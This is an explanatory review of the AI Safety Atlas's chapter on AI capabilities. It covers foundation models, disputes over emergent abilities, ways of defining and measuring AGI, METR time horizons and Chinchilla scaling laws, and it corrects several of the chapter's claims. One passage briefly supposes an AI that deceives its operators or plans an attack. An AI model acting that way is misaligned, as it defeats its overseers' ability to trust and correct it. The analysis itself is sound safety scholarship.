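# The AI Safety Atlas on AI capabilities, scaling and timelines (Chapter 1)

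## What is this chapter, and what does it teach about foundation models?

The AI Safety Atlas is a free online textbook about what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong with it and how people might reduce the danger. Its first chapter, "Capabilities", covers how current AI models work, what people mean by general AI, why bigger models have performed better, and when AI might transform society. Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wrote the chapter at the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) in Paris. Segerie directs CeSIA, which runs training camps and university courses and works on AI governance, according to *Announcing CeSIA*. Grey, the book's primary author, used to write scripts for AI safety videos.

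The book grew out of the Turing Seminar, an accredited course that Segerie taught at two French universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay. In an early application on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, the authors complained that AI safety courses relied on scattered blog posts and papers that used inconsistent terms, and they wanted to replace these with one self-contained text. They wrote the introductory and governance chapters for general readers and the rest for students with technical training, so Chapter 1 is meant to be one of the easier chapters.

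Ryan Kidd funded the start of the work from a budget he had to give away on Manifund. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, also funded the book, which Kidd had thought relatively unlikely. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a second application from early 2025, credits both with funding the first six months. CeSIA reports in *Impact* that it has since reached more than 1,000 students directly.

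Later chapters depend on this one. Grey and Segerie (2024) explain in *Capabilities* that the discussion of risks in Chapter 2 follows directly from an understanding of capabilities, and that the technical and governance proposals after it have to fit both current AI and the AI that forecasters expect. A mistaken claim in this chapter about how capabilities grow would therefore carry over into those proposals.

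### Three texts under similar names

The oldest text is *AI Safety 101: AGI*, a post from late 2023. It covers foundation models, computation and definitions of general AI, followed by a long section on threat models. It then discusses timelines and takeoff (how fast and how unevenly AI would advance past human level).

In 2024 the authors posted a heavily rewritten text, the forum version, on the discussion forum LessWrong as "AI Safety 101: Capabilities". It added a survey of current AI systems, two simple forecasting methods, a discussion of whether scale alone is enough, and three appendices. It dropped the threat models, and risks now have their own chapter in the book. *AI Safety 101* (markov, 2023), posted from Grey's LessWrong account, calls the whole series a work in progress.

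The Atlas version is the chapter on the textbook's website, last updated on 20 November 2024. The listed reading time is 94 minutes, plus 51 for the appendices. Both earlier texts end with a section on takeoff. Grey and Segerie's introduction to the Atlas version lists no such section, although the book's overview, by Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, still includes "different AI takeoff scenarios" among Chapter 1's topics. Readers can find that material in the forum version. Both earlier texts also grade general AI by the length of task on which it beats human experts, while the Atlas version's section on the subject, CeSIA's *Intelligence*, opens with case studies and the history of definitions.

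The November 2024 text of "Capabilities" was written without the AI tools that the authors later used to search hundreds of sources at once. In their 2025 funding application on Manifund, they said they had applied this method only to the Evaluations chapter and parts of the Risks chapter. They also reported that students rated newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 and older ones 3.7. The cheapest funding option, €47,000 for six months, would have paid for rewriting four chapters, not including "Capabilities". The next option, €94,000 for a year, covered all nine. The authors designed the website for frequent edits, so it is worth checking the date at the top of the page before quoting from it.

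### The opening survey

The chapter begins with a survey of what AI can do, which is now its most dated part. The forum version calls GPT-4 a state-of-the-art language model. It says that GPT-1 could barely count to ten in 2018, and it shows how the image generator Midjourney improved between early 2022 and December 2023. The longest example is Voyager, a program that played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write code for each new skill and storing the code for reuse.

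The AI Safety Atlas incorrectly says that GPT-4 scored 90% on the American bar exam and its predecessor 10%. OpenAI reported those numbers as approximate percentiles among test takers, not as marks.

AI models have become much better at writing software since the survey was written. In the forum version, GPT-4 is praised as a programmer for being able to implement complex functions, which are pieces of a program. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put models' success rate on hour-long software tasks above 40%, up from below 5%. Even that measurement is now a year old, and models have gone well past it. The survey is still useful as a record of how AI was progressing up to 2024, but not as a guide to current systems.

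### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

Most of the chapter's technical argument relies on a few terms. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and developers measure the amount of training text in tokens. Loss measures how bad the model's predictions are, so lower is better.

CeSIA uses the example sentence "The cat sat on the …". If the next word in the training text is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. With a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. Training averages this loss over an enormous number of tokens and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the average.

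Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla, a 2022 model from the AI company DeepMind, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The forum version confuses this slightly by measuring compute in FLOP per second, which is a unit of chip speed, not of the total operations in a training run.

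### How a foundation model comes about

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021, revised 2022). They used it for a model that developers train on broad data, usually by self-supervision, and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. CeSIA's *Foundation Models*, the Atlas version of this material, takes its basic definition, its accounts of transfer and homogenization, and three of its diagrams from that paper.

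Before foundation models took over, a team that wanted a program to recognize dogs had to collect pictures, pay people to label them and train a model for that task alone. Labels were expensive, and little carried over to the next task. Self-supervised learning avoids the need for labels by using parts of the data itself as the answers. In CeSIA's example, a model is given the top half of a photograph and predicts the bottom half, and training corrects the prediction against the real picture. After very many photographs, the model has learned that grass tends to continue below trees and that dogs appear in parks, even though nobody labeled the dogs. Models trained to predict the next word learn grammar and a good deal of meaning in the same way.

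An earlier version of the chapter, *AI Safety 101: AGI*, wrongly expands SSL as "semi-supervised learning", a different technique that mixes labeled with unlabeled examples, a few paragraphs after quoting Bommasani's definition with the correct term. The forum and Atlas versions both have "self-supervised". Anyone teaching from the 2023 post should correct this, because not needing labels is what let the training data grow so large.

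This first stage, called pre-training, produces a model with broad abilities that is not specialized for any particular task. Developers then adapt it. In fine-tuning, they change the model's parameters by training it further on a narrower set of examples. One form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgments of the model's answers to train it to follow instructions more closely. In prompting, the user writes an input that draws out the desired behavior without changing the parameters.

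Foundation models are easy to adapt because of transfer, which means using what a model learned in pre-training on a task it was not trained for. The extreme case is few-shot learning, where a few examples are enough. A user can type three film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" and add a fourth without a mark, and the model will usually supply the missing word. Zero-shot learning requires only a description of the task. CeSIA warns that if useful knowledge can transfer in ways nobody planned, so can biases and unwanted behavior.

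The chapter's two-stage account is still a fair first sketch, but two parts of it need adjusting. CeSIA writes that adaptation has to preserve the safety properties established "during pre-training". In practice, developers instill most of a model's safe behavior afterwards, in fine-tuning, and the usual worry is that someone else's later fine-tuning will remove it. The chapter also mentions reinforcement learning mainly as a way to make models more helpful. Since OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, developers have put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from this second-stage training.

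### Cost and homogenization

CeSIA warns that a single huge model serving everybody is hard to control, since changing one behavior can have unpredictable effects on its other abilities. A training run for a model of GPT-4's size can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few organizations can build base models and decide what goes into them, and power may concentrate around those organizations. A small firm can still adapt an existing model with little data, provided the model's owner sells access or publishes the parameters. The 2023 text adds that a smaller model may do a narrow job just as well for much less money.

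Homogenization means that many products are built on the same few models. A flaw in one of these models can appear in every product built on it. Bommasani and colleagues also saw a benefit, since improvements to a model spread in the same way.

The worry is most serious for safeguards. CeSIA warns of correlated failures across "multiple safeguards or backup systems". Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital runs two automated checks on prescriptions, and each misses one dangerous error in 100. If the checks fail independently, both miss the same error about once in 10,000 cases. If both run on the same underlying model and share all its blind spots, both miss the same one in 100, and the second check adds nothing. This is the best argument in this part of the chapter, and it doesn't depend on assumptions about future AI.

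### Does emergence come in jumps?

The chapter claims too much about the last risk, emergence. CeSIA uses the word both for abilities that nobody explicitly trained and for abilities "entirely absent in smaller versions" of a model. The first sense is close to that of Bommasani and colleagues and implies no jump. The second matches the one in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues (2022). CeSIA goes further, writing that emergence "often happens discontinuously", which makes new abilities and risks hard to predict.

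CeSIA supports the claim about new abilities by citing the 2020 paper on scaling laws by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. This is an odd choice, because Kaplan's team measured a smooth fall in loss as models grew and only suggested that smooth progress might hide qualitative changes.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a problem has a ten-token answer and the grader accepts only a perfect one. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it passes with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1% at p = 0.5, about 3% at 0.7, about 35% at 0.9, and about 90% at 0.99. As the model's per-token accuracy improves steadily, its score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

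Schaeffer's team tested this on arithmetic with models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring an exact match, the models improved gradually rather than suddenly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

*AI Safety 101: AGI* and the forum version both use an example with the same weakness. They show pictures from Parti, a Google image generator, at four sizes. Parti starts to spell the words on a sign correctly somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. Those two sizes are almost sevenfold apart, and there are no pictures from sizes in between. Spelling a whole phrase is also a pass-or-fail test, so a steep but smooth improvement would produce the same four pictures.

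One objection to Schaeffer's argument is that people often care about pass-or-fail results. A multiplication answer with one wrong digit is wrong, and an attack on a computer system either gets in or doesn't. Another objection comes from experiments by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), who compared models by pre-training loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On some benchmarks, performance was no better than guessing until loss fell below a threshold, and only then improved. This pattern also held under continuous metrics, so pass-or-fail scoring can't fully explain it.

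So "often happens discontinuously" is too strong. Sudden rises in test scores are common, but it is unsettled whether the underlying learning is also sudden, and the answer probably differs from task to task. This matters beyond Chapter 1 because Grey and colleagues give "unexpected capability jumps" as one reason why AI is hard to regulate. There is still a case for having safeguards ready in advance, since many dangerous abilities are pass-or-fail. The claim that nobody can predict them is weaker. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear earlier. In some cases they could use this to predict its arrival in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

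## How does the chapter define and measure general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but researchers disagree about how many tasks it must do and how well. In the Atlas version, CeSIA treats this as a problem of units. Nobody can enforce a speed limit using a report that an object "moved 5" without knowing whether that means meters or feet, and claims that AI is close to human level have the same problem. Grey and Segerie therefore review five approaches to intelligence and choose the one they think people can measure.

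### Five approaches to intelligence

The oldest approach is Alan Turing's imitation test of 1950, in which a machine does well if people who converse with it can't tell it from a human. CeSIA objects that language models can often pass such tests while lacking basic reasoning skills, which was a fairer complaint in 2024 than it is now. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) makes the more durable objection that the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

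Another approach is to ask whether a machine is conscious or truly understands anything. The AI Safety Atlas sets this approach aside because nobody knows how to measure consciousness, and because an AI without consciousness could still make damaging decisions.

Others have compared machines with the brain. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, wanted systems that rival the brain "in complexity and speed". CeSIA answers that modern AI works well without copying the brain, and that a system's structure reveals little about its dangers. This is slightly unfair to Gubrud. His definition, which Morris and colleagues quote at length, also required the systems to be usable wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence.

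The most serious alternative to the chapter's chosen definition is based on how efficiently a system learns. AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources. AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into skills.

CeSIA defines general AI by capabilities, meaning what a system can do, how well, and over what range of tasks. It does this for safety reasons, because an AI that can deceive its operators or plan an attack is equally dangerous whether it gained that ability by learning efficiently, by memorizing or through "real understanding".

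That reasoning works for a system whose abilities stay fixed after testing, but the abilities of future systems may change. Chollet argues that developers can make a system skilled at any known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score on that task is poor evidence of how the system will cope with a new one. He has also used this argument to criticize language models. Suppose testers check a model for fifty dangerous abilities and find none. If the model learns quickly from experience, it may still acquire one of them a month after release, which nobody could have predicted from the test results.

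Morris and colleagues, who also prefer to define general AI by capabilities rather than processes, accept much of this. They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, since nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. The two sides are closer than they look in the Atlas, because learning is itself a capability, and testers can measure it by setting unfamiliar tasks and counting how many examples the system needs.

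### Two axes

CeSIA measures capabilities along two axes. Performance is the share of skilled adults a system outperforms, and generality is the share of cognitive tasks on which it does so. CeSIA would rather report that a system "outperforms 75% of skilled adults on 30% of cognitive tasks" than argue whether the system is human-level.

A chess engine such as AlphaZero outperforms all humans but only on about 0.01% of cognitive tasks, so it counts as narrow AI. GPT-4 outperforms roughly half of skilled adults on perhaps 15–20% of tasks, such as basic writing and coding, and matches or slightly exceeds unskilled people on a wider range. The AI Safety Atlas calls GPT-4 an early form of AGI.

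The Atlas then places three older concepts on the same grid. Transformative AI (TAI), as Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016, is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Atlas suggests that a system might do this by outperforming 60% of humans on half of all cognitive tasks, or 99% on a critical 20%. Human-level AI equals people in essentially all economically valuable work, which the Atlas translates as outperforming 99% of skilled adults at most non-physical cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. It is at the top corner of the grid, outperforming 100% of humans on nearly 100% of tasks.

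Some of these translations lose part of the original meaning. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects on society, which also depend on prices, laws and how quickly firms adopt the technology, so no pair of percentages can settle whether a system is transformative. The Atlas does concede that TAI has no fixed thresholds. Human-level AI is placed far above an ordinary skilled person. Bostrom's definition requires a system to greatly exceed everybody, but the performance axis stops at 100%, so such a system gets the same mark as one that barely beats the best human.

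### Where the percentages come from

The AI Safety Atlas credits the grid to Morris and colleagues. The table omits their Level 0, which is for things without AI, such as calculators.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
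| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None (this would be ASI) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so testers would compare an AI's English writing only with that of fluent, literate adults. The paper classes systems as narrow or general instead of scoring generality as a percentage, and a general system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues considered a rule such as passing 90% of a benchmark but declined to set one. They expected the right figure to be very high but probably below 100%, and they left open which tasks the benchmark should contain.

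The percentages of tasks are therefore CeSIA's own addition, and the chapter gives no source for GPT-4's 15–20%. It cites a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 only for the description of the model as an early AGI. Morris and colleagues had rated the language models of September 2023 "Competent" at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and "Emerging" at most others. The chapter uses nearly the same examples, so CeSIA may have turned that rating into a number.

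A percentage for generality means little without an agreed list of tasks. If the list is translating, summarizing, playing chess, planning a trip and calming an angry customer, an AI that is good only at translating does well on one task in five, or 20%. If translation is then split into 16 language pairs, the same AI does well on 16 of 20 tasks, and its generality rises to 80%. AlphaZero's 0.01% has the same problem. It implies a list of 10,000 tasks if only chess is counted, but 30,000 if Go and shogi, which AlphaZero also plays, are counted as separate tasks.

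This makes the grid less useful for choosing safety measures. The AI Safety Atlas suggests that 90% performance on 30% of tasks might call for different measures than 60% performance on 70%. A regulator couldn't apply such a rule without the list of tasks, and would also want to know which ones make up the 30%. As Morris and colleagues point out, an AI that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics may be especially dangerous. The Atlas proposes adding further variables, including how autonomously a system operates and what it tends to do by default, and describes the result as "extremely accurate", but it can't be while one of the main axes has no unit.

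The Atlas version also misdates OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, twice citing it as "OpenAI, 2014". OpenAI launched in December 2015, and the definition comes from its 2018 charter, the date that Morris and colleagues give. They match this definition to their "Exceptional" level, while most others fit "Competent", so two people using the word AGI can mean systems two levels apart. Other definitions are based on economic results instead of ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output among them.

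### Attempts to supply the list

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its test is adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on test scores. The test covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, and an AI that earns all 100 counts as AGI.

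| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Anybody can check these scores, unlike the 15–20% in the Atlas version, because the paper describes the tasks behind each one. The breakdown is more useful than the total. It shows that GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, such as remembering next week what a user explained today. This test of capabilities therefore includes an item on learning, which was Chollet and Wang's concern.

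Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to reward breadth, but different weights would change the scores. If they had dropped memory storage and counted mathematics twice, GPT-5 would have scored 67% and GPT-4 31%. With equal weights, an AI that couldn't store memories but had perfect marks in every other domain would score 90%, a high score for a system that forgets everything. The scores also depend on which release was tested. GPT-4 got no points for vision because the tested release couldn't take in images, although other releases could. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so its 57% shouldn't be taken as the state of AI today.

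The list also leaves out one of the two axes, since it sets a fixed standard instead of counting how many people an AI outperforms. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier efforts, including this one, for missing parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. The paper is Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, and Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both. It proposes ten faculties, including attention, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and social cognition. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the system's percentile for each faculty.

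The proposal from Burnell and colleagues is the best fix so far for the Atlas's grid. It keeps the percentiles, names the areas to test and avoids a single total that could hide a serious weakness. But it is still a plan, and it shows profiles only for hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

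### Measuring by the length of the task

The forum version includes a different measure, (t,n)-AGI, which comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and was dropped from the Atlas version. An AI is a t-AGI if it does better on a cognitive task than a human expert given the same time t. For example, a one-minute AGI beats experts who each have one minute. The number n extends the comparison to groups. A (one year, eight billion)-AGI would outperform all of humanity working together for a year, which is roughly what Ngo expects of a superintelligence.

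In 2024 the AI Safety Atlas guessed that existing systems were one-second AGIs, were approaching one minute, and "might be a few years away" from one hour. It offered thin evidence, citing an informal estimate that people needed about three minutes per problem to be as useful as GPT-4 in one role. That suggests a level of about three minutes for that kind of work but doesn't establish a level for cognitive tasks in general. The Atlas also acknowledged that the measure ignores how many copies of the AI run at once and how much computing they use, and that nobody had settled which tasks to include.

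METR later made task length measurable. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) name Ngo's proposal as a forerunner. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run about thirty times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR measured difficulty by the average time their successful attempts took.

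The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, and h is the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter, or some 10 minutes for this model. The same curve puts its success rate at about 20% on tasks of a little over four hours.

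Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. That is almost four doublings from 50 minutes, or one about every three months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that public models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

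The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. As Cotra explains, METR then had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, which would put Opus 4.6's anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

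Even a precise time horizon wouldn't be the standard unit the chapter calls for. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does.

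A time horizon also tests something different from t-AGI. Ngo's measure compares the quality of work that an AI and an expert produce in the same amount of time. METR uses human time only to grade the difficulty of a task, and the model passes if its answer meets a fixed standard, however long it took. The horizon is set at a 50% success rate, and people also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks in Kwa and colleagues' study. A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably solve some two-hour tasks and always fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

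The range of tasks matters most, and METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The people timed for the human baseline were also new to each task. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems, so a task that METR counts as a day's work might take someone who knows the project an hour or two.

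Models do worse on the tasks in METR's newest tests that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The technology writer Ramez Naam sees a similar gap in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimates that time horizons at 80% success extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those on real tasks inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Naam made his own conversions between quite different kinds of data, so the direction of the gap is more believable than the exact ratios.

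For software, the forum version's guess of "a few years" was too long, since models could do tasks of about an hour within roughly a year and can now do far longer ones. It is harder to judge whether one-hour AGI in Ngo's sense has arrived, because nobody has yet tested whether models beat experts on an agreed range of cognitive tasks, including those where success is hard to check.

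## How does the chapter explain scaling, and is scale enough?

Grey and Segerie attribute most of the progress in foundation models to scale, meaning more parameters, training data and compute. The Atlas version's section on this, *Scaling*, starts from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Sutton saw a pattern repeat over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helped at first, but then progress stalled and a simpler method that could use more computing power overtook theirs. In chess, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs based on expert knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

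Sutton's lesson leaves room for human ingenuity. Grey and Segerie distinguish general algorithms, which make better use of compute on any problem, from engineering that builds knowledge of one problem into the program. Sutton warned only against the second. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, counts as a general algorithm because it has no built-in grammar or vocabulary.

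The line between general methods and built-in knowledge isn't sharp. Grey and Segerie treat the success of convolutional networks in image recognition as a win for general methods. But in *Forecasting*, the chapter's appendix on trends, they explain that these networks have a built-in structure suited to spatial patterns, which helps when data is limited. They also cite a Google experiment in which a convolutional network trained on four billion images only matched transformers that had used similar compute. Built-in knowledge seems to matter less as training grows, as Sutton would expect. But his lesson doesn't imply that today's general methods will be enough.

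### Dividing a compute budget

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more training data. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 40% of a dataset takes about as much compute as training a 200-billion-parameter model on 4% of it. Developers can use scaling laws to help make this choice. These are fitted formulas for how loss falls as parameters, data and compute grow.

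In 2020, Kaplan's team at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as compute, model size or data increases, provided the other two aren't holding the model back. For ten times the compute, they advised using about 5 times the parameters and 2 times the data. The forum version sums up such laws in a formula that multiplies powers of compute, model size and data size together. This formula is misleading because it implies that a large enough model could make up for having almost no data.

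DeepMind came to a different conclusion two years later. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models. In one experiment, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. The smallest models had too few parameters to learn well and the largest were trained on too little text, so models of intermediate size had the lowest loss. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of data grew in almost equal proportion. Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times as much of each, roughly the square root of ten.

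Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and took some of their losses from partway through, when the rate was still high. Those losses were worse than a short run with a suitable schedule would have produced, which skewed the estimate toward larger models. Many of the 2020 models were also very small. When DeepMind tested both recommendations on a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, its own 2.8-billion-parameter model beat the 4.7-billion-parameter model that Kaplan's law suggested.

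### The formula at work

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

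To test the law, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
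| **Predicted loss** | **1.99** | **1.94** |

Limited training adds almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size does, so the model was too big for its compute budget. Chinchilla typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14.4%, compared with about 13.6% for Gopher. The gap is larger on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

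The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors in one of DeepMind's charts and fitted the formula again. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the errors worse. The original constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new ones give about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The new constants predict losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla still has the lower loss, but by about half as much as under the original constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the practical advice.

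The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss of much larger models. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), researchers fitted it to smaller runs and found that its predictions got worse the further they extrapolated.

Grey and Segerie also present 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio for "optimal performance". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people also cares about running costs, which are lower for smaller models. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute, but each answer would cost roughly half as much.

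The Atlas version adds the "broken" scaling laws of Ethan Caballero and colleagues (2023), which join several power-law segments into one curve. These can describe plateaus and cases where performance gets worse before it gets better. But the data may not show a bend beyond the largest model trained so far, so even these curves can't rule out surprises like the disputed jumps in ability.

### Strong scaling, weak scaling and scaffolding

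The strong scaling hypothesis holds that larger versions of current foundation models, trained with more compute and data, will be enough for transformative AI and perhaps superintelligence. Grey and Segerie count OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and DeepMind's safety team among its supporters. The DeepMind team expected to need few fundamental innovations, but its recipe included reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as next-word prediction.

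In the Atlas's version of the weak scaling hypothesis, scale remains the main driver, but developers also need targeted improvements, not fundamental breakthroughs, to get past particular bottlenecks.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who coined both terms, meant something much more demanding by the weak hypothesis. The forum version quotes him as saying that, if it is true, researchers would have to replicate a mammalian brain "module by module". They would need compute because the modules are large and because it helps in the search for the right algorithms, but they would still have to invent each piece.

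This matters for one of the chapter's examples, Yann LeCun's H-JEPA, which is a plan for a machine made of separate modules, including an explicit model of how the world works. H-JEPA fits Gwern's weak hypothesis well but the Atlas's poorly, because LeCun wants to replace the current approach rather than patch it. The sentence that gives H-JEPA as an example is nearly identical in both versions, so the Atlas seems to have softened the definition and kept the example.

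The chapter's third possibility is that progress continues through scaffolding even if the underlying models stop improving. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, look things up or check its work. Grey and Segerie compare a model to a transistor, which does little alone but can be part of a supercomputer.

Scaffolding can make a model more reliable on long tasks by catching its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 0.6% of the time. If the scaffolding catches nine out of ten mistakes and makes the model try again, the success rate rises to about 59%. The gain depends on catching the mistakes, which is easy when a program can test the answer and hard when nobody agrees on what a good answer is. Grey and Segerie go too far when they write that there seems to be no upper limit as long as either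 scale or scaffolding keeps improving.

### How much progress comes from algorithms?

Grey and Segerie's main evidence for strong scaling is their claim that algorithms account for only 35% of performance gains in language models "in 2024", and scale for the other 65%. They cite a paper that Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published in 2024, but its data run from 2012 to 2023, so the figure doesn't describe gains in 2024 itself. The split is also very uncertain. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a summary of research on the subject, puts the share from algorithms at anywhere from 5% to 40%.

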